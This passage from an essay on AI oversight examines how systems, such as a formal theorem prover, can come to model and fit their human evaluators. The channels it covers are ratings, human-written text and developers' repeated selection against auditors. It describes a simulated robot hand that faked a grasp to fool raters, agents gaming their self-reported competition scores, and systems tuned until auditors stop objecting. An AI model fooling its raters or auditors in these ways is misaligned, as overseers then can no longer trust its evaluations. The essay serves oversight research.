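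Current models can identify individual writers far better than BERT could. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, and the models had neither web access nor a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of about 15,000 reviews by 3,342 people. Its accuracy ranged from zero for reviewers it rated least familiar to 76 per cent for those it rated most familiar.

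A restricted system trained on unsigned text couldn't attach names this way, but it could still learn that certain habits go together, as Andreas's network did. The evidence varies by kind of trace.

The choice of problem reveals a good deal about who wrote a scientific paper. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only five keywords from each of 34 new papers on language processing and asked it to name two researchers working on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12 per cent of the time, and 53 per cent of the time when it had the title and abstract. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time when it was given the full text and asked to name the author.

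In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a title and abstract and had them choose the author from five candidates. The best model was right 69 per cent of the time when the wrong candidates came from any field and 42 per cent when they worked on similar topics, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Gloire and Mitra attribute the model's success on similar topics to how researchers frame problems, but the wording of the abstracts could also have helped. Twenty graduate researchers were right only 11 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so their score is a poor standard for what people can do.

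Notation and style also identify programmers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports a method that matched code to its author about two-thirds of the time among hundreds of people, using one sample from each. Formal proofs may reveal less about individuals. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory*, a finished proof reflects the software tools as much as the author. Mathlib's reviewers also remove much of the individual style that remains.

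The evidence on typical errors comes mainly from beginners. Ross and colleagues found that a network trained on full editing histories learned more about students' habits than one trained on finished programs. Published proofs leave out most false starts, so they probably reveal less than drafts would about how mathematicians go wrong. The errors that survive publication matter more for an audit, because the author and often a referee have already missed them. It is unknown whether networks learn a general pattern from such errors.

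Explanations could reveal the most about evaluators, though this is conjecture. A mathematician who writes "clearly" before one step and spends a page on another is guessing that readers will accept the first without proof and doubt the second. A network that learns to predict these choices might also learn what writers expect of their readers, and the people who check a prover's work are the same kind of reader. One could test this by asking mathematicians which steps of unfamiliar proofs they would accept without further argument, then checking whether a probe on the network predicts their answers better than the steps' actual difficulty does.

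## Human choice among candidate systems as a channel

Developers could train a prover only on computer-generated statements and use Lean to grade every attempt, so that no human proofs enter the data and nobody rates the outputs. People would still choose the network's design, the test problems, and which checkpoints (copies saved during training) to keep. If a version wrote strange proofs, they would reject it, look for the cause and try again until the results looked right.

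Such choices are routine. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives the example of BERT, the language network that Geva and colleagues later used. For smaller tasks, BERT's developers restarted training several times and kept the version that did best on a fixed set of examples.

### Why this pressure might be weak

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant use the term *outer-loop optimisation* for the way human choices among candidate systems push a project towards systems that fool their auditors. In-loop optimisation is the automatic updating of a system's weights.

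Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than in-loop pressure because it acts less often. AlphaProof had about 80 million formal statements to practise on, and its attempts at them could change its weights. A team that audited one version a day would make only 365 choices a year.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives another reason, which doesn't depend on frequency. Suppose one in ten of the systems a team trains is good, and an audit passes 90 per cent of good systems and 10 per cent of bad ones. Of 100 systems, nine good ones and nine bad ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being good. If the team discards every failure and starts again from an unrelated idea, that chance stays the same however many systems it discards. If the team instead trains against the audit, and a small change to the weights would get any bad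 system past it, training will probably find that change. The chance that a passing system is good is then no higher than the original one in ten.

Debugging lies between the two. Engineers who fix the cause of a flaw improve the system. But if they just keep suppressing whatever the auditor notices until the auditor has no more objections, every bad system eventually passes. The post concedes that developers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but argues that this is still much closer to random retries than to training.

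### How a test set leaks into the chosen system

Statisticians have studied this problem with a test set in place of the auditor. Their field, *adaptive data analysis*, covers the effects of using the results of one analysis to choose the next analysis of the same data. Here the data are a *holdout set*, examples that developers keep out of training and use to measure accuracy.

If developers fix k systems before they see any scores, the probability that at least one score on n examples is wrong by more than ε is at most

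2k exp(−2ε²n).

With 1,000 test problems, a single system's score is within 4.3 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence. For the same confidence that the scores of 1,000 systems are all within the margin, it only has to widen to 7.3 points, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of systems.

This guarantee fails once developers use a score to decide what to build next. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the new system then depends on the holdout set, so the set no longer gives an independent estimate. In the worst case, the error grows with the square root of k itself.

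Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem using random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then let the 500 with the strongest training correlations vote on each label. Although the labels were random, the vote was right more than 63 per cent of the time on the holdout set. Each selected variable matched about 50.6 per cent of the holdout labels by luck, and the vote combined these small advantages. On fresh data, the vote did no better than guessing.

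Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout set. For each quantity that the analyst wants to check, the algorithm called Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
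3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single example, so the analyst can't fit chance patterns in the sample. A holdout set of n examples can support exponentially many checks in n, as long as no more than roughly n² of them reveal overfitting. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false success, although its reported accuracy could be off by up to four points.

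### An auditor in place of a test set

Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which accepts any yes-or-no check, so the check could be a mathematician's verdict on a prover. The guarantee then depends on how many different sequences of verdicts the developers could have received before building their latest version.

Suppose the developers pick an auditor at random from a large pool. Let β be the greatest chance, over all versions designed without knowledge of this auditor, that a version is bad and the auditor approves it. Each possible sequence of verdicts might lead the developers to a different next version. With H possible sequences, the chance that the version they actually build is bad and gets approved is at most H × β.

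| What developers hear before building version 20 | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| Only "no", because they stop at the first approval | 1 |
| "Yes" or "no", with at most two approvals | 191 |
| "Yes" or "no", without a limit | 524,288 |
| "No" each time, with one of ten reasons | 10¹⁹ |

If β is one in 10,000, the second row gives a chance of at most 1.9 per cent, while the last two rows give no guarantee. The first row shows why discarding failures and starting again is so safe, because the developers learn nothing from repeated bare rejections that would help them fit their next version to the auditor's tastes.

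These are worst-case limits, and developers mostly use an auditor's reasons to fix real faults. An auditor who gives no reasons is little help with debugging, so a team has to balance useful comments against the independence of later audits. As one compromise, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that reveals a competitor's new score only if it clearly beats their previous best. An auditor could likewise say only whether a new version is clearly better than the last.

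The analogy doesn't hold for errors that all the auditors share, because β is then large from the start, and limiting what the auditor says doesn't reduce it.

### Private tests before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, collects human choices on a much larger scale. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models.

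In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of their models and published only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for vision models. Google had ten. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on the site.

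To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the benefit of private testing, but their paper reports it inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

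LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive. The response adds that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so chance could explain the difference in their scores. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from such chance differences. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

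LMArena also argues that any sizeable gain must come from a substantially better model. This assumes that voters prefer a model only because it is better, which Meta's entry gives reason to doubt. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a score of 1417, but Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Meta had released a different version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and its answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AINews reports that the released version ranked below several older rivals when LMArena tested it.

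Meta may have produced that style through training rather than by choosing among its 27 variants, and Singh and colleagues couldn't see the variants' scores. The episode is therefore good evidence that a model can fit voters' tastes, but we can infer little from it about how much selection alone contributed.

### The best of 27

A variant can come out well ahead by chance alone. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and voters like their styles equally. Their scores would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, based on the margins of error in Singh and colleagues' test. The highest of 27 such scores is, on average, two standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would appear about 20 points better than average. In a retest with new votes, its expected lead would be zero.

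Suppose the variants are still equally good but differ in how well their style suits voters, also with a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the winner leads by about 28 points. Luck and taste vary by the same amount, so on average each accounts for half the lead.

| Average lead of the winner | First test | Retest with new voters | Test of quality alone |
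|---|---|---|---|
| Variants differ only by luck | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Variants also differ in style | 28 | 14 | 0 |

Fresh votes therefore remove the part of the score that came from luck, but not the part that came from matching voters' tastes, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones. Collecting more votes before choosing makes the chosen variant match those tastes more closely. If the scores contained no luck, the company would always pick the variant that best suited voters, and that variant's 20-point lead would survive every retest.

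The same could happen to the Lean-graded prover. If a mathematician read proofs from 27 equally capable versions and kept a favourite, the released version would tend to share that mathematician's taste, even though nobody had rewarded any proofs. But one choice among 27 conveys fewer than five bits, so it can't closely match many separate tastes.

### When outer-loop pressure stops being weak

Experience with test sets suggests that ordinary selection often has little effect. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, trying 30 random combinations of settings in each run. Choosing the best combination on the test set, rather than on separate validation data, raised test scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on a standard image task and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. *Model Similarity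 Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes similar evidence from two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, where new test sets showed little or no overfitting of this kind.

Adding more candidates doesn't change this much. If candidates vary independently, the best of 27 is two standard deviations above average, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of a million is 4.9. Building each round of candidates from the previous winner has a much larger effect. Ten rounds of 27 could move a system 20 standard deviations towards an auditor's taste, compared with about 2.8 for the best of 270 unrelated candidates. This assumes exact scores and equally wide variation in every round, so real gains would be smaller, but they can accumulate over rounds, unlike gains from unrelated candidates.

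Fregonara and colleagues used a random search that ignored earlier scores, and they warn that methods that use those scores could overfit more. AI research agents already use such methods. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an agent that edits a training script, trains a model, checks it on validation data and uses the result to decide what to try next. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents entered machine-learning competitions. Choosing their final entries by the hidden test scores instead of the validation scores would have raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gap came from reusing the validation data, and part from agents gaming their self-reported scores.

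Searching for systems that people like is slower because someone has to judge each candidate. Developers could remove that limit by training a reward model on the auditor's verdicts and letting an agent use it to compare thousands of versions. The outer loop would then work much like training on ratings.

Using the same auditors throughout also strengthens the pressure, since each round of repairs can fit their habits more closely. Competition organisers avoid the equivalent problem by deciding the final ranking with test labels that never affected the public leaderboard. A prover's developers could similarly reserve a mathematician who had seen none of the earlier versions. Each mathematician can fill this role only once, because if they reject the prover and the team repairs it in response, the next version is already partly adapted to them.

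## How much about people each channel can carry

Reserving a mathematician who has seen none of the earlier versions works, like the reusable holdout, by limiting how much information reaches the developers. Information theory puts similar upper limits on what a system could learn about people from ratings and from human-written data, though training will usually pick up less.

### Measuring what depends on the evaluator

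If J is a judgement, E is facts about the evaluator and Q is the output's true quality, the amount of evaluator-specific information in the judgement is the conditional mutual information

I(J; E | Q) = H(J | Q) − H(J | Q, E).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an outcome known in advance has 0. The first term is the uncertainty about the judgement that remains once we know how good the proof is. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the evaluator. The difference is how much knowing the evaluator reduces the uncertainty, which is also how much the judgement reveals, on average, about the evaluator.

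Suppose a long, wrong proof goes at random to one of two raters. One approves every long proof and the other rejects every long proof. The verdict is as uncertain as a coin toss if we don't know who the rater is, and certain if we do, so it carries 1 bit of information about the rater. If both raters decided by tossing a coin, the verdict would be just as uncertain, but knowing the rater wouldn't help predict it, so it would carry no information about the rater. A verdict from Lean's kernel also carries no information about a rater, because it depends only on whether the proof is valid.

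*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses a similar formula to measure how much feedback reveals about what people want, given the context. Developers hope to collect this information, but they also collect information specific to the evaluators along with it. Cao's argument relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which also applies here. If a system learns about its raters only through their ratings, its weights can't contain more information about them than the ratings do.

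### Ratings

A yes-or-no rating carries at most 1 bit of information. Shao and colleagues' experts chose among three marks, so each choice carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to whole training runs. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each could get at most 320,000 bits from its rewards. The 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. In the smaller run, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so hardly any of those bits could be about a person.

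Human raters make mistakes that do concern them. If a rater departs from the truth on 10 per cent of proofs, someone who knows which proofs are correct can already predict most of the ratings. The remaining uncertainty per rating is at most

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

If the mistakes are so systematic that someone who fully knew the rater's habits could predict every one, all 0.47 bits per rating could be information about the rater. A set of 50,000 ratings then carries at most about 23,000 bits about the rater, or 3 kilobytes.

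Purely random slips reveal much less, because knowing the rater doesn't help predict which ratings are wrong. The 50,000 ratings show only how often the rater slips. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand, this rate carries about 7 bits of information in total.

Even systematic errors would usually reveal much less than the 3-kilobyte limit. Suppose all of a rater's mistakes follow one rule, such as approving wrong proofs that are long, and that rule is one of a million possibilities. Identifying the rule takes 20 bits, and once the ratings have revealed it, further ratings reveal nothing more about the rater's mistakes. A rater would need hundreds of unrelated habits to come close to the limit.

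Developers can't calculate the true figure from the ratings alone. In a model of hurried raters, Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B as

η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would see on careful reflection, β is how closely the rater attends to it, and η is a default, such as a liking for familiar formats. If raters choose A 60 per cent of the time, the log-odds are about 0.4. A might be slightly better and the raters attentive (Δ = 0.4, β = 1), or A might be much better and the raters mostly inattentive (Δ = 4, β = 0.1). Or the answers might be equally good and the raters might prefer A's format. All three explanations produce the same ratings, so collecting more of them would not show which is correct.

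Attention, β, multiplies the difference in quality but not the raters' default preference. When β is zero, the ratings contain no information about quality but can still show what the raters like by default. Hurrying raters therefore reduces what developers learn about the answers without necessarily reducing what the system learns about the raters. If β is known and there is no default, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to tell which answer is better.

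### Choices among systems

Choosing one of N systems conveys at most log₂ N bits, so keeping one of 27 versions conveys up to 4.8 bits, and ten such choices convey up to 48. A daily yes-or-no verdict conveys up to 365 bits in a year. Much of this information may be about the quality of the versions rather than about people, because people often keep a version that is better.

Auditors can convey far more if they explain their verdicts. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which measures how much information researchers' descriptions of their models contain, counts 10 bits for each word drawn from a controlled vocabulary of 875 words. At that rate, a 200-word comment could carry 2,000 bits, more than bare daily verdicts would carry in five years. But the comment reaches the developers first, and the system receives only what their changes pass on.

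### Human-written data

Text carries a few bits per word, because much of each word is predictable from what came before. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) reports 4.55 bits per word for a leading language model of the time, and estimates 3.46 bits for a word when the three before it are known. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek's *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) uses contexts of up to about 10,000 characters and estimates less than half a bit per character, which is also a few bits per word. At 4 bits per word, the 23,000 bits from the ratings would fill about 6,000 words, the length of a long magazine article.

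Training sets are much longer than that. AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion fragments of code and mathematical writing. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a figure for ordinary English equivalent to 3.7 bits per fragment. Code and formal mathematics may be more predictable, but even at 1 bit per fragment the total would be 300 billion bits, or about 37 gigabytes.

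| Source | Most it could carry | What those bits concern |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 ratings, 10% random slips | About 7 bits | The rater's error rate |
| 50,000 ratings, 10% systematic errors | About 23,000 bits | The rater's habits |
| One choice among 27 systems | 4.8 bits | Quality and the chooser's taste |
| A daily yes-or-no verdict for a year | 365 bits | Quality and the auditor's taste |
| 300 billion fragments at 1 bit each | 300 billion bits | Mostly mathematics and code |

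The last row isn't directly comparable with the ratings, because most of the information in a proof is about mathematics. But even if only one bit in a million were about the writers, the text would carry 300,000 bits about them, 13 times the maximum for the ratings. The writers may not resemble the system's evaluators, though.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Bits differ greatly in how useful they are. A rater's date of birth takes about 15 bits to specify and is worthless to a prover, but one bit is enough to specify whether the rater checks the case n = 0, which could determine whether they accept a wrong proof.

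A few bits can also select something the system has already learned. Suppose a prover has learned from human writing what 1,000 kinds of mathematical reader expect from a proof. Ratings need to supply at most 10 bits to pick out the kind that resembles the raters. The prover can then use everything it learned from text about such readers, however many bits that took. The ceiling on ratings therefore limits only what they add to what the prover learned from text.

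A small addition to a pretrained language model can greatly improve its mathematical skill. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that would adapt a model to a task, counting any examples or weight changes as part of the program. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their pretrained models began at 2.6 to 29.6 per cent accuracy. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model to 72.2 per cent. Pretraining was essential, as a smaller model's best result was 67.6 per cent after pretraining but 1.1 per cent from random weights.

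Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) needed even less. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, they used rewards for correct answers to train just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and raised a model's accuracy on the same kind of problem from 76 to 91 per cent. Training the 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83 per cent. Their explanation is that rewards show which features of a solution matter, while in imitation every detail counts as equally worth storing. They also note that the pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would fit the idea that the reward mostly selected an existing ability.

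These results concern arithmetic and algebra, so they are only indirect evidence that ratings can select a model of people. Karvonen's chess network is more direct evidence, because a single vector controlled how skilled a player it imitated. Once someone has found that vector, one bit is enough to specify whether to add or subtract it.

A prover that has never seen human writing starts without this knowledge. It has to learn about its raters from scratch during training, and it can learn no more about them than their ratings can convey. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, uses this difference to explain why reward improves language models so quickly. It argues that pretraining leaves them only a few bits away from the desired behaviour, whereas older game-playing systems had to learn everything from reward and needed enormous amounts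 of play. A prover without human text could easily learn that long proofs get better marks, but it would find it much harder to learn how mathematicians read.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by algorithms is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

### Shah's argument about usefulness

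Shah objects that a useful system needs many bits of information about what people want, because most of what a powerful system could do would be of no use to anyone. If one plan in a billion is worth carrying out, picking it out takes about 30 bits. People have to supply those bits, perhaps through ratings, examples or a goal they write into the program. A system that receives fewer bits will tend to be less useful, so developers who try to keep out all information about people will lose performance.

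Shah thinks it is much easier for a system to learn general reasoning from people than to discover it without their help, which would take something like evolution. Each additional bit that people specify about good decision-making should speed up the search. Garrabrant was less sure that human decisions are a good source of this information, and thought developers might do as well by drawing on theories of how an ideal reasoner would decide.

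The argument is convincing against any plan to remove all information about people, but much weaker as a case that a useful system needs evaluator-specific information. A mathematician who states a theorem in Lean tells the prover exactly what to prove without revealing which gaps in a proof they would overlook. In the formula, what people want helps define Q, the quality of an output, while their errors in judging it fall under E. But ratings contain both kinds of information, and Xing's result shows that the two can't be separated using ratings alone.

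### Judging results and judging reasoning

In a recorded conversation with Garrabrant in February 2021, Shah began by arguing that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on the source of its feedback. On this view, people could train a system to do physics without teaching it much about themselves, but a system for sales or marketing would have to understand people however it was trained.

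Garrabrant replied that the feedback matters when people supervise how a system reaches its answers. Two examples are iterated distillation and amplification, in which a system learns from human experts who solve problems with AI assistants, and debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges the arguments. If people had a knack for solving differential equations that had nothing to do with being human, but that they couldn't write down as code, a system might learn it from them without learning about people. But in amplification and debate, people also oversee the work, and Garrabrant thought that oversight would bring in much more of how people think.

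Shah agreed, and admitted not having appreciated this when the conversation began. Feedback on results can be largely independent of people, because a prediction in physics is right or wrong whoever checks it. Feedback on the process will contain a lot of information about people unless there is a correct way to judge reasoning that doesn't depend on them. Shah guessed that judging the process would give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but said the number was made up. For sales or marketing, Shah guessed an increase of about 1 per cent, because the task already involves so much about people.

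Feedback on each step of a proof can carry more information about the evaluator than feedback on the result, partly because it involves more judgements. If a mathematician gives a 200-step proof a single yes or no and errs systematically 10 per cent of the time, the answer carries at most 0.47 bits about the mathematician. If they mark every step with the same error rate, the maximum rises to 94 bits. Judging steps can also leave more room for taste, since whether a step was promising or well explained is less objective than whether the conclusion follows. Lean can check a proof step by step too, but its verdicts on validity carry no information about an evaluator. Judging the process is therefore a problem mainly where people have to rely on their own standards.

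Shah and Garrabrant's positions are compatible once the formula separates quality from the evaluator. The task determines how much quality depends on people. An advertisement has to persuade people to be good, while a proof's validity doesn't depend on what they think. What else the judgements reveal about the evaluators is determined by the feedback. For a prover or a physics system, where quality hardly involves people, the source and type of feedback can account for most of what the system learns about them.

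Neither of them thought that counting bits would settle how dangerous a system is. Garrabrant accepted that judging the process would add little information in marketing, but suspected that it would bring the system closer to manipulation. When an audience member said that mutual information was too low a bar for human modelling, Garrabrant replied that it was never meant as the final measure. Garrabrant also suggested that iterated distillation and amplification, done properly, should solve physics problems almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the people. Developers can try a modest version of this by having mathematicians from different traditions supervise separate copies of a prover. If the copies reason differently on problems they solve equally well, they have probably learned something about their supervisors.

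## Whether the model sits in the weights or in the training loop

If two copies of a prover reason differently because different mathematicians supervised them, the difference must be in their weights, which are all the copies keep from training. But the weights might contain only habits that suit each group. Information about what the mathematicians like and overlook could still exist only in their ratings, in the reward model trained on those ratings, and in the mathematicians themselves.

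Whether the human model sits in the weights or in the training loop matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation, but not for their worry about audits. Developers usually release the weights without the rest of the training loop, and a human model that exists only in the unreleased part can't help the released system predict which mistakes a new overseer will make.

### Three positions and their tests

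A part of a training process contains a model of an evaluator if someone could predict the evaluator's particular judgements from that part alone. On the *weights view*, the finished network contains such a model. On the *loop view*, only the training loop does, and the weights hold the results of running it. On the *joint view*, predicting the judgements requires both the network and the loop.

Some evidence supports the weights view. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) found that trained agents had learned about the preferences of people in their environment, and that extracting this information let a separate predictor work with less data. However, an evaluator may not be part of the agent's environment and may only score the results. Karvonen's chess network also stored a human trait in its weights, but the trait belonged to the people who produced its data.

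RLHF fits the joint view better, because recovering the raters' ranking from a trained policy also requires the starting weights. Even with both the policy and the starting weights, absolute rewards can be determined only up to a context-dependent baseline. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) makes this point about a related problem.

Each view can be tested:

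- **Stop training and change the evaluator.** If the weights hold only results, the system will go on suiting the old evaluator. The test is fair only if the system has some way to notice the change, such as a name at the top of the page.
- **Move the weights to a new task that the same evaluators judge.** If the weights hold a model of those people, the network should suit them there too, or learn to do so from less feedback than a network that other people trained.
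- **Remove the reward model and try to predict how the evaluators would judge new outputs.** The joint view implies that the finished weights won't be enough, but that adding something from the loop, such as the starting weights, will help.

### The robot hand that seemed to grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human choices between video clips. Three processes ran at the same time. A person compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie or said that they couldn't compare them. A reward model, separate from the policy, learned to predict these choices. As the policy acted, a standard learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that this model predicted. For the robots, the reward model had only two layers of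 64 units.

The researchers also hand-coded the assumption that a person has a 10 per cent chance of answering at random, however obvious the better clip is. This was a very crude human model, and it existed only in the training loop. It changed what the reward model learned from each choice, but the policy never received it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of the same project, describes a robot that developers were training to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand in front of the object, in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp to the people watching the clips. The developers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

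OpenAI doesn't report any of the three tests on this robot, but we can work out roughly how they would go. If training stopped and a new evaluator watched from the side, the hand would still move to the place that had fooled the old viewer. To adjust to the new view, the policy would need the camera's position as an input and practice with cameras in different places. If the camera never moved during training, nothing rewarded the policy for tracking it.

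Next, suppose the same people watch through the same camera while the robot learns to push the object instead. If the policy had learned that these viewers can't judge depth, it could use that to fake a push as well. But training with one camera on one task probably taught it only where to put its arm, in which case it would have to learn to fake a push from scratch.

If the reward model were removed, a trained robot hand would still only appear to grasp the object. But someone with only the policy would learn that this pose pleased the evaluators, and almost nothing about how they would judge a slow grasp or a dropped object. The reward model would be a better guide to those judgments. The view that the human model sits in the training loop therefore fits the robot hand best.

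The white lines make it harder to call this a model of the evaluators. Adding them removed much of the error that the hand had exploited, without changing the evaluators or anything stored in the weights. The error depended on the scene and the camera angle as well as the person looking, so even a perfect record of the evaluators' psychology would not have fully explained it.

### Images fitted to a neuron

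An experiment on monkeys' brains separates fit from weights more cleanly. In 2019, Ponce and colleagues looked for images that would make individual neurons in the visual cortex of macaques fire strongly. The neuron plays the part of the evaluator, with its firing as the rating. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe the method, which has three components: a network that generates images, a neuron, and a search procedure. It repeats the following cycle:

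1. The search procedure proposes a set of codes, which are lists of numbers.
2. The generator turns each code into an image.
3. The neuron responds to each image, which gives each code a score.
4. The search procedure combines and alters the codes that scored well to produce the next set.

The generator had learned to make images before the experiment began, and its weights never changed during it. Only the codes did.

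Xiao and Kreiman measured how well this works by replacing the living neuron with a unit in an artificial vision network, so they could compare the results with more than 1.4 million photographs. One unit had learned to detect goldfish. The best of 10,000 random photographs gave it an activation of 30.67, and the best photograph in the whole collection, a goldfish, gave 40.55. The search generated 10,000 images, in 500 rounds of 20, and the best one gave 72.42.

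The tests clearly show that all the information specific to the neuron is in the scores, the codes and the images. If the search stops and a different neuron replaces the first, the last image still suits the first neuron. The generator's weights transfer to any new neuron, but they contain nothing about the first. Xiao and Kreiman got similar results on units from different layers and different networks, and a generator trained on pictures of places worked about as well as one trained mostly on pictures of objects. Without the neuron's responses, the search has nothing to guide it.

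Selection can therefore fit outputs very closely to an evaluator without changing any weights. Developers of restricted systems can run the same kind of search around a finished prover. If they generate many proofs of a theorem and keep the one a reward model scores highest, users will receive proofs that suit the raters, even though inspecting the prover's weights would reveal nothing about those raters.

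The generator, though, had already learned from photographs what shapes, textures and objects look like, so the search only had to select among images it could already produce. Similarly, a few ratings can select something that a prover has already learned from human writing.

The winning image also gives only a partial account of the neuron, although *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* treats images from the same kind of search as pictures of the information that a site in the brain encodes. Xiao and Kreiman found that searches with different starting points ended in different images that scored about equally well. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common, and a single neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.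 As with the robot's pose, an outsider with one optimised image knows only one thing that the evaluator scores highly.

### What the embodied-agents theorem leaves open

The "good regulator" theorem that Virgo and colleagues proved for embodied agents comes closest to supporting the claim that a system which reliably satisfies an evaluator must contain a model of that evaluator. But the theorem doesn't establish where the model is.

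The theorem concerns an agent with internal state x and an environment with state y. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer specifies a *good set* G of pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that (x, y) never leaves once it is inside.

Given such a set, the observer can attribute a belief to the agent in each of its states:

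ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

An agent in state x "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany x. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility that a careful reasoner could not rule out, though it may include others.

For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 24 degrees and on at 20, and it succeeds if the room stays between 19 and 25. Once the cycle is under way, the heater is on only at temperatures from 20 to 23 and off only from 21 to 24. These pairs of heater state and temperature make up R. So the observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 20 and 23 degrees when the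 heater is on, and between 21 and 24 when it is off.

But the thermostat stores only one bit, on or off. The observer worked out the ranges from facts about how the room warms and cools, which the thermostat does not contain. So an interpretation can be correct even when much of its content comes from outside the system.

The observer also decides what counts as the agent. If the agent is the robot hand's finished policy, we can attribute to its fixed weights a belief that viewers like this pose, but that belief never changes. If the agent is the whole training loop, its beliefs can change as new comparisons arrive. The theorem allows both descriptions, so it can't determine which is right. It also requires success at every step from some point on, which no training loop achieves while it is still learning. An observer would have to start counting from a later step or choose a good set that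 tolerates some failures.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs about the grader

To test whether weights track an evaluator, one can change what a system believes about the evaluator and see whether its behaviour follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did this with language models. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, so a habit that merely earns high reward doesn't count.

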